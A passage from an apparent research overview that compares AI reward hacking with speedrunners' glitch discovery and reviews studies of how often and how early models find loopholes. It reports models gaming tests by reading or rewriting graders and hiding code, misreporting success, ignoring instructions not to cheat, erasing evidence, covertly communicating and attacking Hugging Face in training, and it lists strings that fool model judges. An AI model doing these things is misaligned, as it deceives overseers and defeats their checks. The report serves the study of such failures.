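Other agents did look for ways around a restriction. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how Alibaba's Qwen team tried to stop its agents from using certain functions of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agents tried to get the same result with different commands.

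A much more serious case came to light in July 2026. For over two months, OpenAI models in training had exploited flaws in one of the company's internal systems, first to pass messages to each other and later to control the system. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. The company fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. They then got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Rogero writes that they were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests.

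Hardening may work better in Thaman's benchmark partly because the agents had no internet access and only 15 minutes per task. An agent with more time and broader access has more places to look for another loophole once the obvious one is closed.

### Cheating found during other tests

Many of the best-documented unprompted cases come from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. In METR's tests, o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run.

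METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the scoring code. Reading the code makes flaws easier to find and may also prompt the model to look for ways to game the score. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with different software around the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the code.

In one RE-Bench task, o3 had to write a fast program, and the grader had already calculated the correct result for comparison. The program that o3 wrote searched the grader's memory for that result and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing, so that it appeared to take almost no time. On another task, o3 replaced the grading function with one that always gave a perfect score.

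Many attempts at reward hacking failed. On one task, agents often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR still counted this as reward hacking because models might have learned the habit from successful hacks in training.

METR used two methods to find such cases, and each missed some. On one set of runs, a search for suspiciously high scores found three hacks, and a language model reading the records found four. Two hacks appeared in both sets, so METR knew of five in all. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two overlapping samples, and their formula gives a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 2, or six hacks, for these runs. This estimate is very rough and leaves out any hack that neither method could have detected.

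Bercovich and colleagues measured how much a monitor depends on the agent's words. They had GPT-5.4 judge the *Terminal Wrench* hacks, using a threshold at which it wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts. It caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 44% when it saw just the agent's actions and their results. A catalogue of unprompted cheating therefore probably misses more of the hacks that agents carry out without comment than of the hacks they discuss.

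By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to undermine one of METR's main measurements. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its usual setup. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

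On one task, Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Several other organisations have reported high rates, though they counted different things. Rogero lists an earlier METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode test. Cursor, which makes programming software, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a well-known set of programming problems. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

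The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where agents break into simulated systems to find hidden strings of text. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models took shortcuts or used prohibited methods, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. The tasks require breaking into systems, so an agent can cheat by breaking into something outside the permitted area.

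AISI also found that the models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. When the testers asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Agents also cheat in everyday work. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce searched real programming sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

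Rogero compares several studies and finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. In a benchmark of impossible programming tasks, more capable models also generally cheated more, except among Claude models. A third study found that more capable models cheat less.

### A borrowed *StarCraft* bot

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra cheated in StarSkirmish, a contest in which language models write bots that play the 1990s strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. Each model gets an hour to write a bot, and the bots then play each other and some written by people (Kotzer, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*).

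Astra's bot kept losing to the human-made bots in a contest. Astra then downloaded Stardust, a strong bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had created in 2020, and entered it in place of its own. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored an earlier version of Astra's code and let Astra continue.

A few hours later, McPheeters said that Astra could beat top bots, Kotzer reports. But according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), McPheeters asked online two days after the rollback whether Astra could avoid going "0 — 1000", and answered two hours later that it couldn't.

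*StarCraft* recorded Stardust's wins correctly, but those wins didn't measure how well Astra could write a bot. Astra didn't find a flaw in the game or in the contest's scoring. The closest case in speedrunning is a runner who submits someone else's video.

### Asked, not asked, and asked not to

The agents in *Terminal Wrench* were told to cheat and hacked in 58% of attempts, while the highest rate on Thaman's standard tasks was 14%. The difference doesn't measure the effect of the instruction, because *Terminal Wrench* used only tasks on which a hack was possible and the two studies used different models. *Terminal Wrench* also includes 2,352 attempts without the instruction, but only those that succeeded honestly, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of unprompted cheating.

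The kinds of exploit are easier to compare. Agents most often handed in work that looked finished but wasn't, whether or not anyone had asked them to cheat.

METR found that telling o3 not to cheat had surprisingly little effect. It took a task on which o3 often reward hacked, added different sentences to the instructions, and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reprints the results.

| Added to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
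|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A claim that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, differences of this size could be due to chance. Confusion about what the user wanted doesn't seem to explain the result. METR showed o3 one of its own plans to hack a task and asked ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention. The model answered "no" every time, but on some other tasks it reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted.

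METR had also paid people to attempt the same tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

Later models have ignored such requests too. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a METR study in which an Anthropic agent reward hacked even though its instructions told it not to cheat or use workarounds. In the same study, an OpenAI model didn't use the software it was supposed to use, and it added code that erased the evidence.

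### Where the loophole is and what it takes to use it

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacks into four levels by the part of the system that the model exploits.

| Level | What the model exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that tend to earn a high score | Long or flattering answers |
| Representation | An evaluator that can't tell real reasoning from a shortcut | A guessed answer with invented reasoning |
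| Evaluator | Blind spots of the judge, reward model or verifier | Errors concealed from the judge |
| Environment | The tools, tests and records that the evaluation relies on | Rewritten tests |

The catalogues of agents' exploits contain few feature-level exploits, because automatic tests don't reward a pleasant tone. Keyword gaming probably comes closest. The other levels can be hard to separate. When R1-Zero submitted its empty model, it faked the result of work it hadn't done, a representation-level exploit that worked only because the checker had a blind spot.

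Wang and colleagues expect models to move from the feature level towards the environment level as they become more capable. Thaman's results loosely fit this. The models that rarely cheated mostly copied leaked answers, while o3 and R1-Zero mostly tampered with the evaluation or skipped steps. But the pattern for the first group is based on only a handful of runs, because those models cheated so little.

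Another way to sort the same exploits is by what an agent needs to carry them out.

| Requirement | Examples | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task itself | A program with no real logic; a trivial method that passes | Hollow programs appear in 62% of *Terminal Wrench* hacks |
| Reading the evaluator | Taking answers from the grader's files or memory | 15% of *Terminal Wrench* hacks; 24% of Thaman's exploits were leakage |
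| Writing to the evaluator | Changing a test, a timer or a tool that the tests use | 19% of Thaman's exploits were tampering |
| A known trick or solution | Entering Stardust; retrieving a published fix | 63% of the successes that Cursor reviewed |
| Several coordinated steps | Sol's hidden code; the attack on Hugging Face | No comparable count |

Some exploits fit more than one row. In one, o3 took the grader's answer from memory and also interfered with the timing, so it both read from the evaluator and wrote to it.

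Which loopholes an agent can use also depends on what it can access. Even a very capable agent can't read or change the grader's files if it can't reach them, and an agent without an internet connection can't download somebody else's bot. Moving the grader out of reach can therefore stop tampering, but catching a program that passes a weak test without doing the intended task requires a better test.

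Anthropic's review of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, gives the clearest record of how often a plan with several steps works. According to Rogero, the model sometimes worked out from a question which benchmark it was taking, searched online for the benchmark's answers, and tried to decode them. Anthropic found 18 such attempts, two of which succeeded.

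## Can the first loophole a model exploits be predicted?

Catalogues of exploits record the loopholes agents have found, but a developer about to start a training run would rather know beforehand which one the model will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple way to predict this when one language model judges another's answers. For each behaviour, they multiplied how often the model already produces it by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The behaviour with the highest product was almost always the first one the model exploited.

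### How GRPO turns scores into training

Lyu and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. In their experiments, the model writes a group of eight answers to each problem, and the judge scores each one. The training procedure calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

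Suppose an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected answer scores 0. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5, and the other seven have about −0.35 each. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer gets only about 0.5. In general, if the judge accepts a share *q* of the group, the advantage of an accepted answer is

√(7(1 − *q*) ÷ 8*q*)

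The same answer has a much larger effect on training when the rest of its group fails. If all eight answers get the same score, the group has no effect.

### Exposure

GRPO can strengthen a loophole only if the model tries it and the judge accepts it. Propensity is how often the model tries the loophole before training has rewarded it, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it although the answer is wrong. Exposure is the product of the two. Lyu and colleagues multiply exposure by 256, the number of answers in each training step, to get the expected number of times the loophole is rewarded per step.

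One of their judges accepts a lone "{" as a correct answer to 63% of maths problems. If a model answers "{" 4% of the time, it will earn on average about 6.5 rewards for that answer in each step of 256 answers (256 × 0.04 × 0.63). With the same judge, a model that answers "{" only 0.3% of the time will earn about 0.5.

### Testing the prediction

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), on maths problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. The researchers also used a separate rule-based program to tell real successes from exploits, but its results did not affect training.

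Lyu and colleagues took 14 patterns that earlier researchers had found to fool such judges and tested each one on seven judges, using 471 problems, to measure the false-positive rates. The patterns include stray symbols, random characters, the opening "Thought process:" with nothing after it, text posing as a system message, and a bare claim that the answer is correct.

The model almost never produced these patterns by itself, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. They split the patterns into three groups. Each pattern in a group made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the groups rotated through these percentages across three versions of the model. A pattern's propensity therefore changed between versions, while its false-positive rate with any one judge stayed the same. This is much better evidence about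 cause than a comparison of patterns that happen to be common or rare.

The experiment had 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four of them paired each of four judges with all three versions of the model, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. Another nine runs used three other judges on hard problems, and three control runs used a model whose fine-tuning data contained none of the patterns. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the model on 100 problems, twice each. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.

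The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs.

| Basis of the prediction | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. It is calculated here across the 24 runs with the first four judges. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern to be exploited had the highest product of propensity and false-positive rate, but not the highest value of either.

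A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how well it resisted exploitation. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would start. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps. If *x* is the exposure and *t* is the step at which exploitation starts, the fitted line is

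ln *t* = 5.64 − 1.03 ln *x*

For the "{" example, this gives about step 41 at the higher dose and about step 590 at the lower one, which is long after the run ends. In the waiting-time model described earlier, a searcher needs to succeed only once, but GRPO needs many successes because each one changes the model only slightly. The exploited patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation set in.

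### A harder test with two patterns

In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would be likely to include by mistake. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern and one of exposure's two factors pointed to the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. The table gives one of the two runs for each pair.

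| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim to have solved the problem by an advanced method | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| 1 | Claim that the answer can be proven, without a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| 3 | Claim that the answer can be proven, without a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
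| 3 | Text posing as a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Exposure correctly predicted the first loophole exploited in all six runs. Exploitation began somewhat earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the expected number of steps, but always within the range the researchers had recorded.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The model exploited no pattern in any of the 12 runs on easy problems, even when a pattern's exposure was as high as 9.4. The judges accepted the patterns about equally often on easy and hard problems, so they weren't stricter on the easy ones.

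The difference comes from the other answers in the group. The starting model solved the hard problems only once or twice in eight tries. Early in training, the judges that the model could fool accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. By the formula above, an accepted exploit on a hard problem has about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem.

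On easy problems, a pattern may also do worse than an honest attempt. If the judge accepts 64% of all answers and accepts "{" 63% of the time, then answering "{" is slightly worse than average, and training will tend to discourage it. Lyu and colleagues combined this effect with propensity in a second score:

propensity × (false-positive rate − *q*₀) ÷ √(*q*₀(1 − *q*₀))

Here *q*₀ is the share of the starting model's answers that the judge accepts. This score also correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all 12 main runs. Its AUROC was 0.993, mainly because the patterns that failed on easy problems scored low. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

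### How a second loophole takes over

The same arithmetic explains why the first loophole may not last. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the model exploited "{" first because it produced "{" nearly four times as often as "Thought process:". Once most answers in a group were "{", the judge accepted about 69% of the group. An occasional "Thought process:", accepted 86% of the time, then scored above the group's average. "Thought process:" began to spread ten steps after "{" did and had replaced it by the end of the run.

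Lyu and colleagues saw a second pattern become common in six runs, and each time the judge accepted it more readily than the first. But a pattern can spread only if the model still produces it occasionally. In the first pair in the table, the claim of a proof had the higher acceptance rate, but the model had stopped making that claim before training could reinforce it.

These takeovers also show that patterns with an exposure below 1.92 can still be exploited. None were in the main runs, but three with exposures of 0.89 to 1.46 later took over in the two-pattern runs. Exposure describes the model at the start of training, and the model's behavior and the competition both change after that.

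### Blocking one pattern

Developers often fix the loopholes they know about, so Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the runs with a rule that rejected one pattern regardless of the judge's verdict.

In two runs, blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often did not change which pattern the model exploited first, because the model had been exploiting a different one. In the other two runs, blocking the pattern that the model had exploited first led it to exploit another, only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the original.

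Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted none. In the other run, the fake system message had the highest remaining exposure, but the model first exploited the pattern ranked third. The judge accepted the fake system message 30% of the time but accepted 26% of all answers, so using it brought hardly any advantage.

A developer who audits only the judge might therefore spend effort on a flaw that the model wasn't going to use. Blocking the flaw that the model would have used first helps, but it delayed exploitation by less than a tenth of the run when other patterns were close behind.

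### How far the result reaches

The evidence comes from one small model, one kind of maths problem and 300 steps of training. The 12 successful predictions are not fully independent, because those runs started from only three fine-tuned versions of the model. The method also ranks only patterns that somebody has already listed, and a larger model might find one outside the 14 listed here.

The biggest limitation is that the propensities were artificial. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted all 19, their combined exposure would be below 0.03 rewards a step, about one-seventieth of the exposure of any pattern that came first in a run. Extending the fitted line that far would put the start of exploitation beyond step 11,000, though nobody has tested whether the line holds there. The control runs showed no exploitation.

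Exploitation became more common as the dose rose. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, no pattern at 0.3% was exploited, compared with two of 112 cases at 1.2% and seven of 112 at 4.0%. With so few cases of exploitation, the trend fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). The evidence that exposure predicts which pattern is exploited is stronger than the evidence on how much a higher dose raises the risk.

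### Propensity learned from a few bad examples

A model can also learn a tendency that nobody meant to teach it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can edit both. It can solve the problem, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

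The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including some in which o4-mini couldn't find the answer and cheated. These cheating solutions made up about 1.2% of the examples.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But once reinforcement learning began, several started to exploit the test within 100 steps, and two, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and retrained Qwen2.5-7B the same way, cheating stayed near zero. So the cheating examples caused the difference in that model, although their effect was barely visible in its behaviour before reinforcement learning.

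In a separate test on three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. All three models began cheating latest with 5%, which supports the dose effect that Lyu and colleagues barely detected. But a model's initial tendency to cheat doesn't explain everything, because Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after training on the original mix of examples.

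The examples may also have influenced which loophole the models used, making them more likely to rewrite the test. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. But the two models also differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### When the judge accepts every loophole equally

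CHERRL, an experimental setup for training on open-ended tasks, nearly removes differences in the judge's acceptance. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used one judge to score answers against a list of criteria and a second to add a fixed bonus for a planted feature. The feature was a certain word or phrase, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to discover the bonus by itself.

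The researchers tried each feature on general instructions and on health questions. The model learned to exploit six of the eight combinations, but at very different times.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| General instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
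| General instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good answers and in poor ones during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. Self-praise had the lowest values and took the longest to become common. Wang, Hao and colleagues think that ordinary training suppresses a feature that tends to come with bad answers, so the model has fewer chances to discover the bonus. Six cases are too few to establish this, but they suggest that propensity can fall before the model starts exploiting a loophole.

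The model never exploited the bonus for blessings when following general instructions or the bonus for format when answering health questions. The researchers suspect these features were too rare in those settings.

They also found that a loophole can spread slowly because it is hard to perform. When they told the model directly to produce each feature, it produced the words every time but the format only 66% of the time. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly after the model began to exploit it.

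### The same starting rate can lead to different outcomes

Several of these results depend on how training proceeds as well as on the starting model. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this in 325 training runs on programming problems, using 33 training setups, and recorded the step at which at least half of the model's answers were hacks.

A model that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. The same starting model reached it at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem. Hacking came earlier with more answers per problem, presumably because the model was more likely to hit on a rare hack. It also tended to come earlier when the easy problems were first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when honest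 successes are too scarce to compete with the hacks.

This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within a single run. Deng and colleagues compared whole runs and asked when hacking of any kind would take over. They built a simulator that tracks how often the model gives a correct answer, a hack or something else on each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would take over in eight new setups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of each setup.

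One of their results is harder to explain by exposure. In some runs, the model could earn full reward by passing a few example tests shown in the problem. Among the programs that passed only those tests, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common at first and programs with the expected outputs written in were much rarer, but the rarer kind eventually dominated. This may be another late takeover of the kind Lyu and colleagues saw, since a program with the right outputs written in passes the example tests every time, while an ordinary wrong program passes them only by luck.

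The prediction also depends on how a developer defines a loophole. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the tests for their own programs. Both models often did so from the first step, but their programs couldn't pass the new tests. After about ten steps, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. After about 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time successfully, by replacing the checks with commands that only printed a message.

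If a developer had treated "rewrites the tests" as one pattern, they would have measured a high propensity and a low success rate. But the version that eventually worked was a different, presumably much rarer pattern. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring exact strings, because a judge's acceptance rate for one string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for similar strings.

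### What the experiments find about difficulty

Wu and Tang tested whether a shortage of honest rewards drives models back to hacking by limiting the number of correct answers that could influence each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to rewriting the tests. With easier problems, one model never returned to it, but the other still did. Using *CATCH* (2026), a set of programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, Lyu and colleagues also link the start of hacking to a model's initial tendency to hack and to how hard it is to earn reward honestly.

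Very easy tasks can lead to hacking too. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI training company Prime Intellect, describes experiments in which a small model wrote short texts under rules such as "use no commas" and earned a hidden bonus for including the word "silver". Half the texts contained the word after 38 steps when the rules were too strict to satisfy, after 47 to 51 steps when the model satisfied them from the start, and after 58 to 77 steps when it could still gradually improve.

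The rewards worked differently for the easy maths problems, whose results seem to conflict with this. A model that answers "{" gives up its chance of solving the problem, while a model can add "silver" to a good text without losing anything. If every text in a group already follows the rules, the hidden word is the only difference left for GRPO-style training to reward.

Prime Intellect also found that an instruction can make a hack appear earlier. When the model was told not to write about metals, its use of "silver" began to rise sharply at step 41 instead of step 64. The researchers suggest that mentioning metals increased the model's propensity to use related words.

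### Loopholes that the starting model almost never tried

The clearest case of reinforcement learning finding a rare loophole also comes from Prime Intellect. A model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a reward for using a particular word the instructions didn't mention. The researchers repeated the experiment with six different words.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
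|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" and that rare hacks only take longer to appear. All the starting shares are multiples of 1/640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. But the word was certainly rare at the start, and by step 100 it appeared in nearly half of the stories.

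In this experiment, the reward came every time the word appeared, and the learning rate was 100 times higher than in the maths experiment. With 128 stories a step, "Tuesday" had an exposure of only about 0.2, far below the 1.92 that Lyu and colleagues observed. Any exposure threshold must therefore depend heavily on the training settings. The exact relationship with time also differs, since "forgotten" was five times as common as "midnight" but took off only 1.6 times as fast.

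A one-in-640 habit is still much more common than the patterns in the untouched maths model, which appeared about once in 9,000 answers. In one 300-step run with that model, only 5 of its 76,800 answers matched a pattern, and the patterns never became common. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a similar failure. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of loophole and trained two Qwen3 models on them. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were instructed to look for hacks.

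EleutherAI then switched from reinforcement learning to fine-tuning. According to its *reward hacking indicators*, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of 14 types of exploit and watched for ten other types. At the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), they saw only two exploits of a deliberate type in about 10,000 attempts. Four types, which tended to be more complicated, didn't appear until checkpoint 25. By checkpoint 228, the model used those four in 44% of its attempts.

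This shows that a model can go from never using a loophole to using it often without seeing an example of it. But the model had seen many examples of similar loopholes, and no reward led it to this one, so the result is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning would find by itself.

A model can also keep using a rare find without any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on series of ten *Wordle* games in which the solution was hidden somewhere they could find it. The models remembered earlier games and often played several before they first used the hidden solution. After that, they almost always used it again. Measuring their propensity to use it on the first game alone would have missed this later use.

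### Measuring rare propensities

A developer needs the propensity to calculate exposure, but a tiny propensity is hard to measure. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers for each version of the model and type of problem. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 answers, its true propensity is probably below 0.075%. That gives an exposure of at most 0.19, too low to matter in their short runs. A run with many more steps could still reward such a pattern often enough to matter, so its developer would need a much larger sample.

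EleutherAI tried to estimate a model's exploit rate with a shortcut called importance sampling. The researchers gave the model the first few words of a train of thought that tends to lead to an exploit and let it continue. They then adjusted the rate they observed for how unlikely the model was to begin that way by itself. Early in training, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low.

The trend in the estimates over the first few checkpoints was more useful. It perfectly separated the types of exploit that would become common from those that wouldn't. But this was an easy test, because most of the types that never became common came from models that hadn't trained on exploits at all.

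The estimates were too low partly because the researchers started the model off with reasoning about how to cheat, while most early exploits came from ordinary attempts that happened to pass. In 62.5% of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, the model's reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%. A developer who searches a model's early reasoning for plans to cheat would therefore miss many of the accidental exploits that training may later reinforce.

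## Do people and AI systems find the same kinds of loophole first?

Accidents led to many of the early exploits in EleutherAI's experiment and to some of the speedrunners' glitches. People and AI systems seem to find similar loopholes first when those loopholes are close to something they already do. They differ most when the AI system can reach things that a player with a controller can't.

### Sixteen cases on one scale

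The table compares sixteen of the cases described so far on four properties. People found the first eight, and AI systems found the rest. Access is what the searcher must be able to control or reach to use the loophole. Conditions are what must be true at the same time, apart from being in the right part of the game or task. Partial signals are signs that a searcher with only part of the trick could notice. The last column shows whether the searcher already knew the trick, or a very similar one, from somewhere else.

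The coding is this report's own and serves only as an illustration. Sixteen hand-picked cases are not a statistical sample.

| Case | Found after | Access needed | Conditions | Partial signals | Known from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigame Escape | At most 22 days | Controller | 1 | Not needed | In part |
| Actor jump | 2 days | Controller | 3 | Yes | In part |
| Mid-air item swap | 3 days | Controller | 2 | Yes | In part |
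| Ganondoor | 14 years | Controller | 2 | No | No |
| Stale reference manipulation (SRM) | 21 years | Controller, plus memory tools for planning | At least 3 | Yes, including crashes | In part |
| Bottle damage glitch | 28 years | Controller | At least 2 | None reported | In part |
| ACE in the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2* | 39 years | Controllers | 5 | Only the crash | No |
| ACE in the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.* | 40 years | Controller, plus memory tools for planning | 10 | Almost none | Yes |
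| *CoastRunners* lagoon | Not reported | Game controls | 1 | Yes, points for each target | No |
| *Q\*bert* blinking bug | 2 to 10 hours of training, in one run of three | Game controls | Unknown | None known | No |
| Box surfing | 380 million games | Game controls | At least 3 | Few | No |
| Answering "{" | 40 training steps | The model's own answer | 1 | Not needed | Yes, planted |
| Program with no real logic | One attempt | The files it submits | 1 | Not needed | Probably |
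| o3's replacement of a grading function | One attempt | Writing to the grader | 1 | Not needed | Probably |
| Entering the Stardust bot | One contest | Internet | 1 | Not needed | Yes |
| Decoding BrowseComp's answers | 18 attempts, two of them successful | Internet | 3 | Yes | Probably |

The units of time differ so much that "early" and "late" make sense only within one search. The conditions aren't quite comparable either, because a language model can replace a whole grading function with one command, which counts as a single condition here, while a runner has to build up any change to a game's memory from separate button presses.

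### Simple flaws near ordinary behaviour

The first claim is that people and AI systems both find a flaw early if it takes a single step and lies near ordinary behaviour. The Minigame Escape fits this claim, since the player only has to talk to a shopkeeper from unusually far away. So do programs with no real logic, the most common hack in *Terminal Wrench*. The *CoastRunners* lagoon is also this kind of flaw, but OpenAI didn't report when the agent found it.

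In another example, Lyu and colleagues checked their setup by building a judge that accepted any answer the model had failed to put in the required box. Leaving out the box is an ordinary mistake. The model was exploiting this loophole from step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers.

Ganondoor doesn't fit well, because it needs only a column of light and a door but took 14 years to find. The bottle damage glitch is an even clearer exception. Players found it in October 2026, though *Ocarina of Time* came out in 1998. The player uses a bottled item just as an attack's hitbox (the invisible area where it does damage) disappears. According to GamesRadar+, this can overwrite the attack's damage value, so the player can beat two bosses without the weapons they normally need. A magic spin attack followed by a bottled fairy works fairly reliably. Both moves were in the original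 game, but players had little reason to combine them, and the changed damage probably shows only against certain targets.

These glitches are close to ordinary play in the number of steps they take, but very different from what players normally do. Similarly, "{" is only one character long, but the model almost never produced it by itself.

How often a searcher tries something therefore seems to matter more than how many steps it takes, though it isn't enough by itself. In the main runs, the step at which exploitation began had a rank correlation of −0.51 with propensity and −0.84 with exposure. A value of −1 would mean that patterns with higher scores were always exploited first.

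Players also found some glitches early that were far from ordinary play, such as the jump-slash and hovering tricks in the remake, which Gaming Reinvented considers too finicky to do by accident. These actions may be ordinary for an experienced glitch hunter, who habitually interrupts jumps and uses items at odd moments, but that explanation is circular if we call an action ordinary only after it has led to a quick find. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring propensity before training, but nobody has measured it for glitch hunters.

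### Long chains without partial signals

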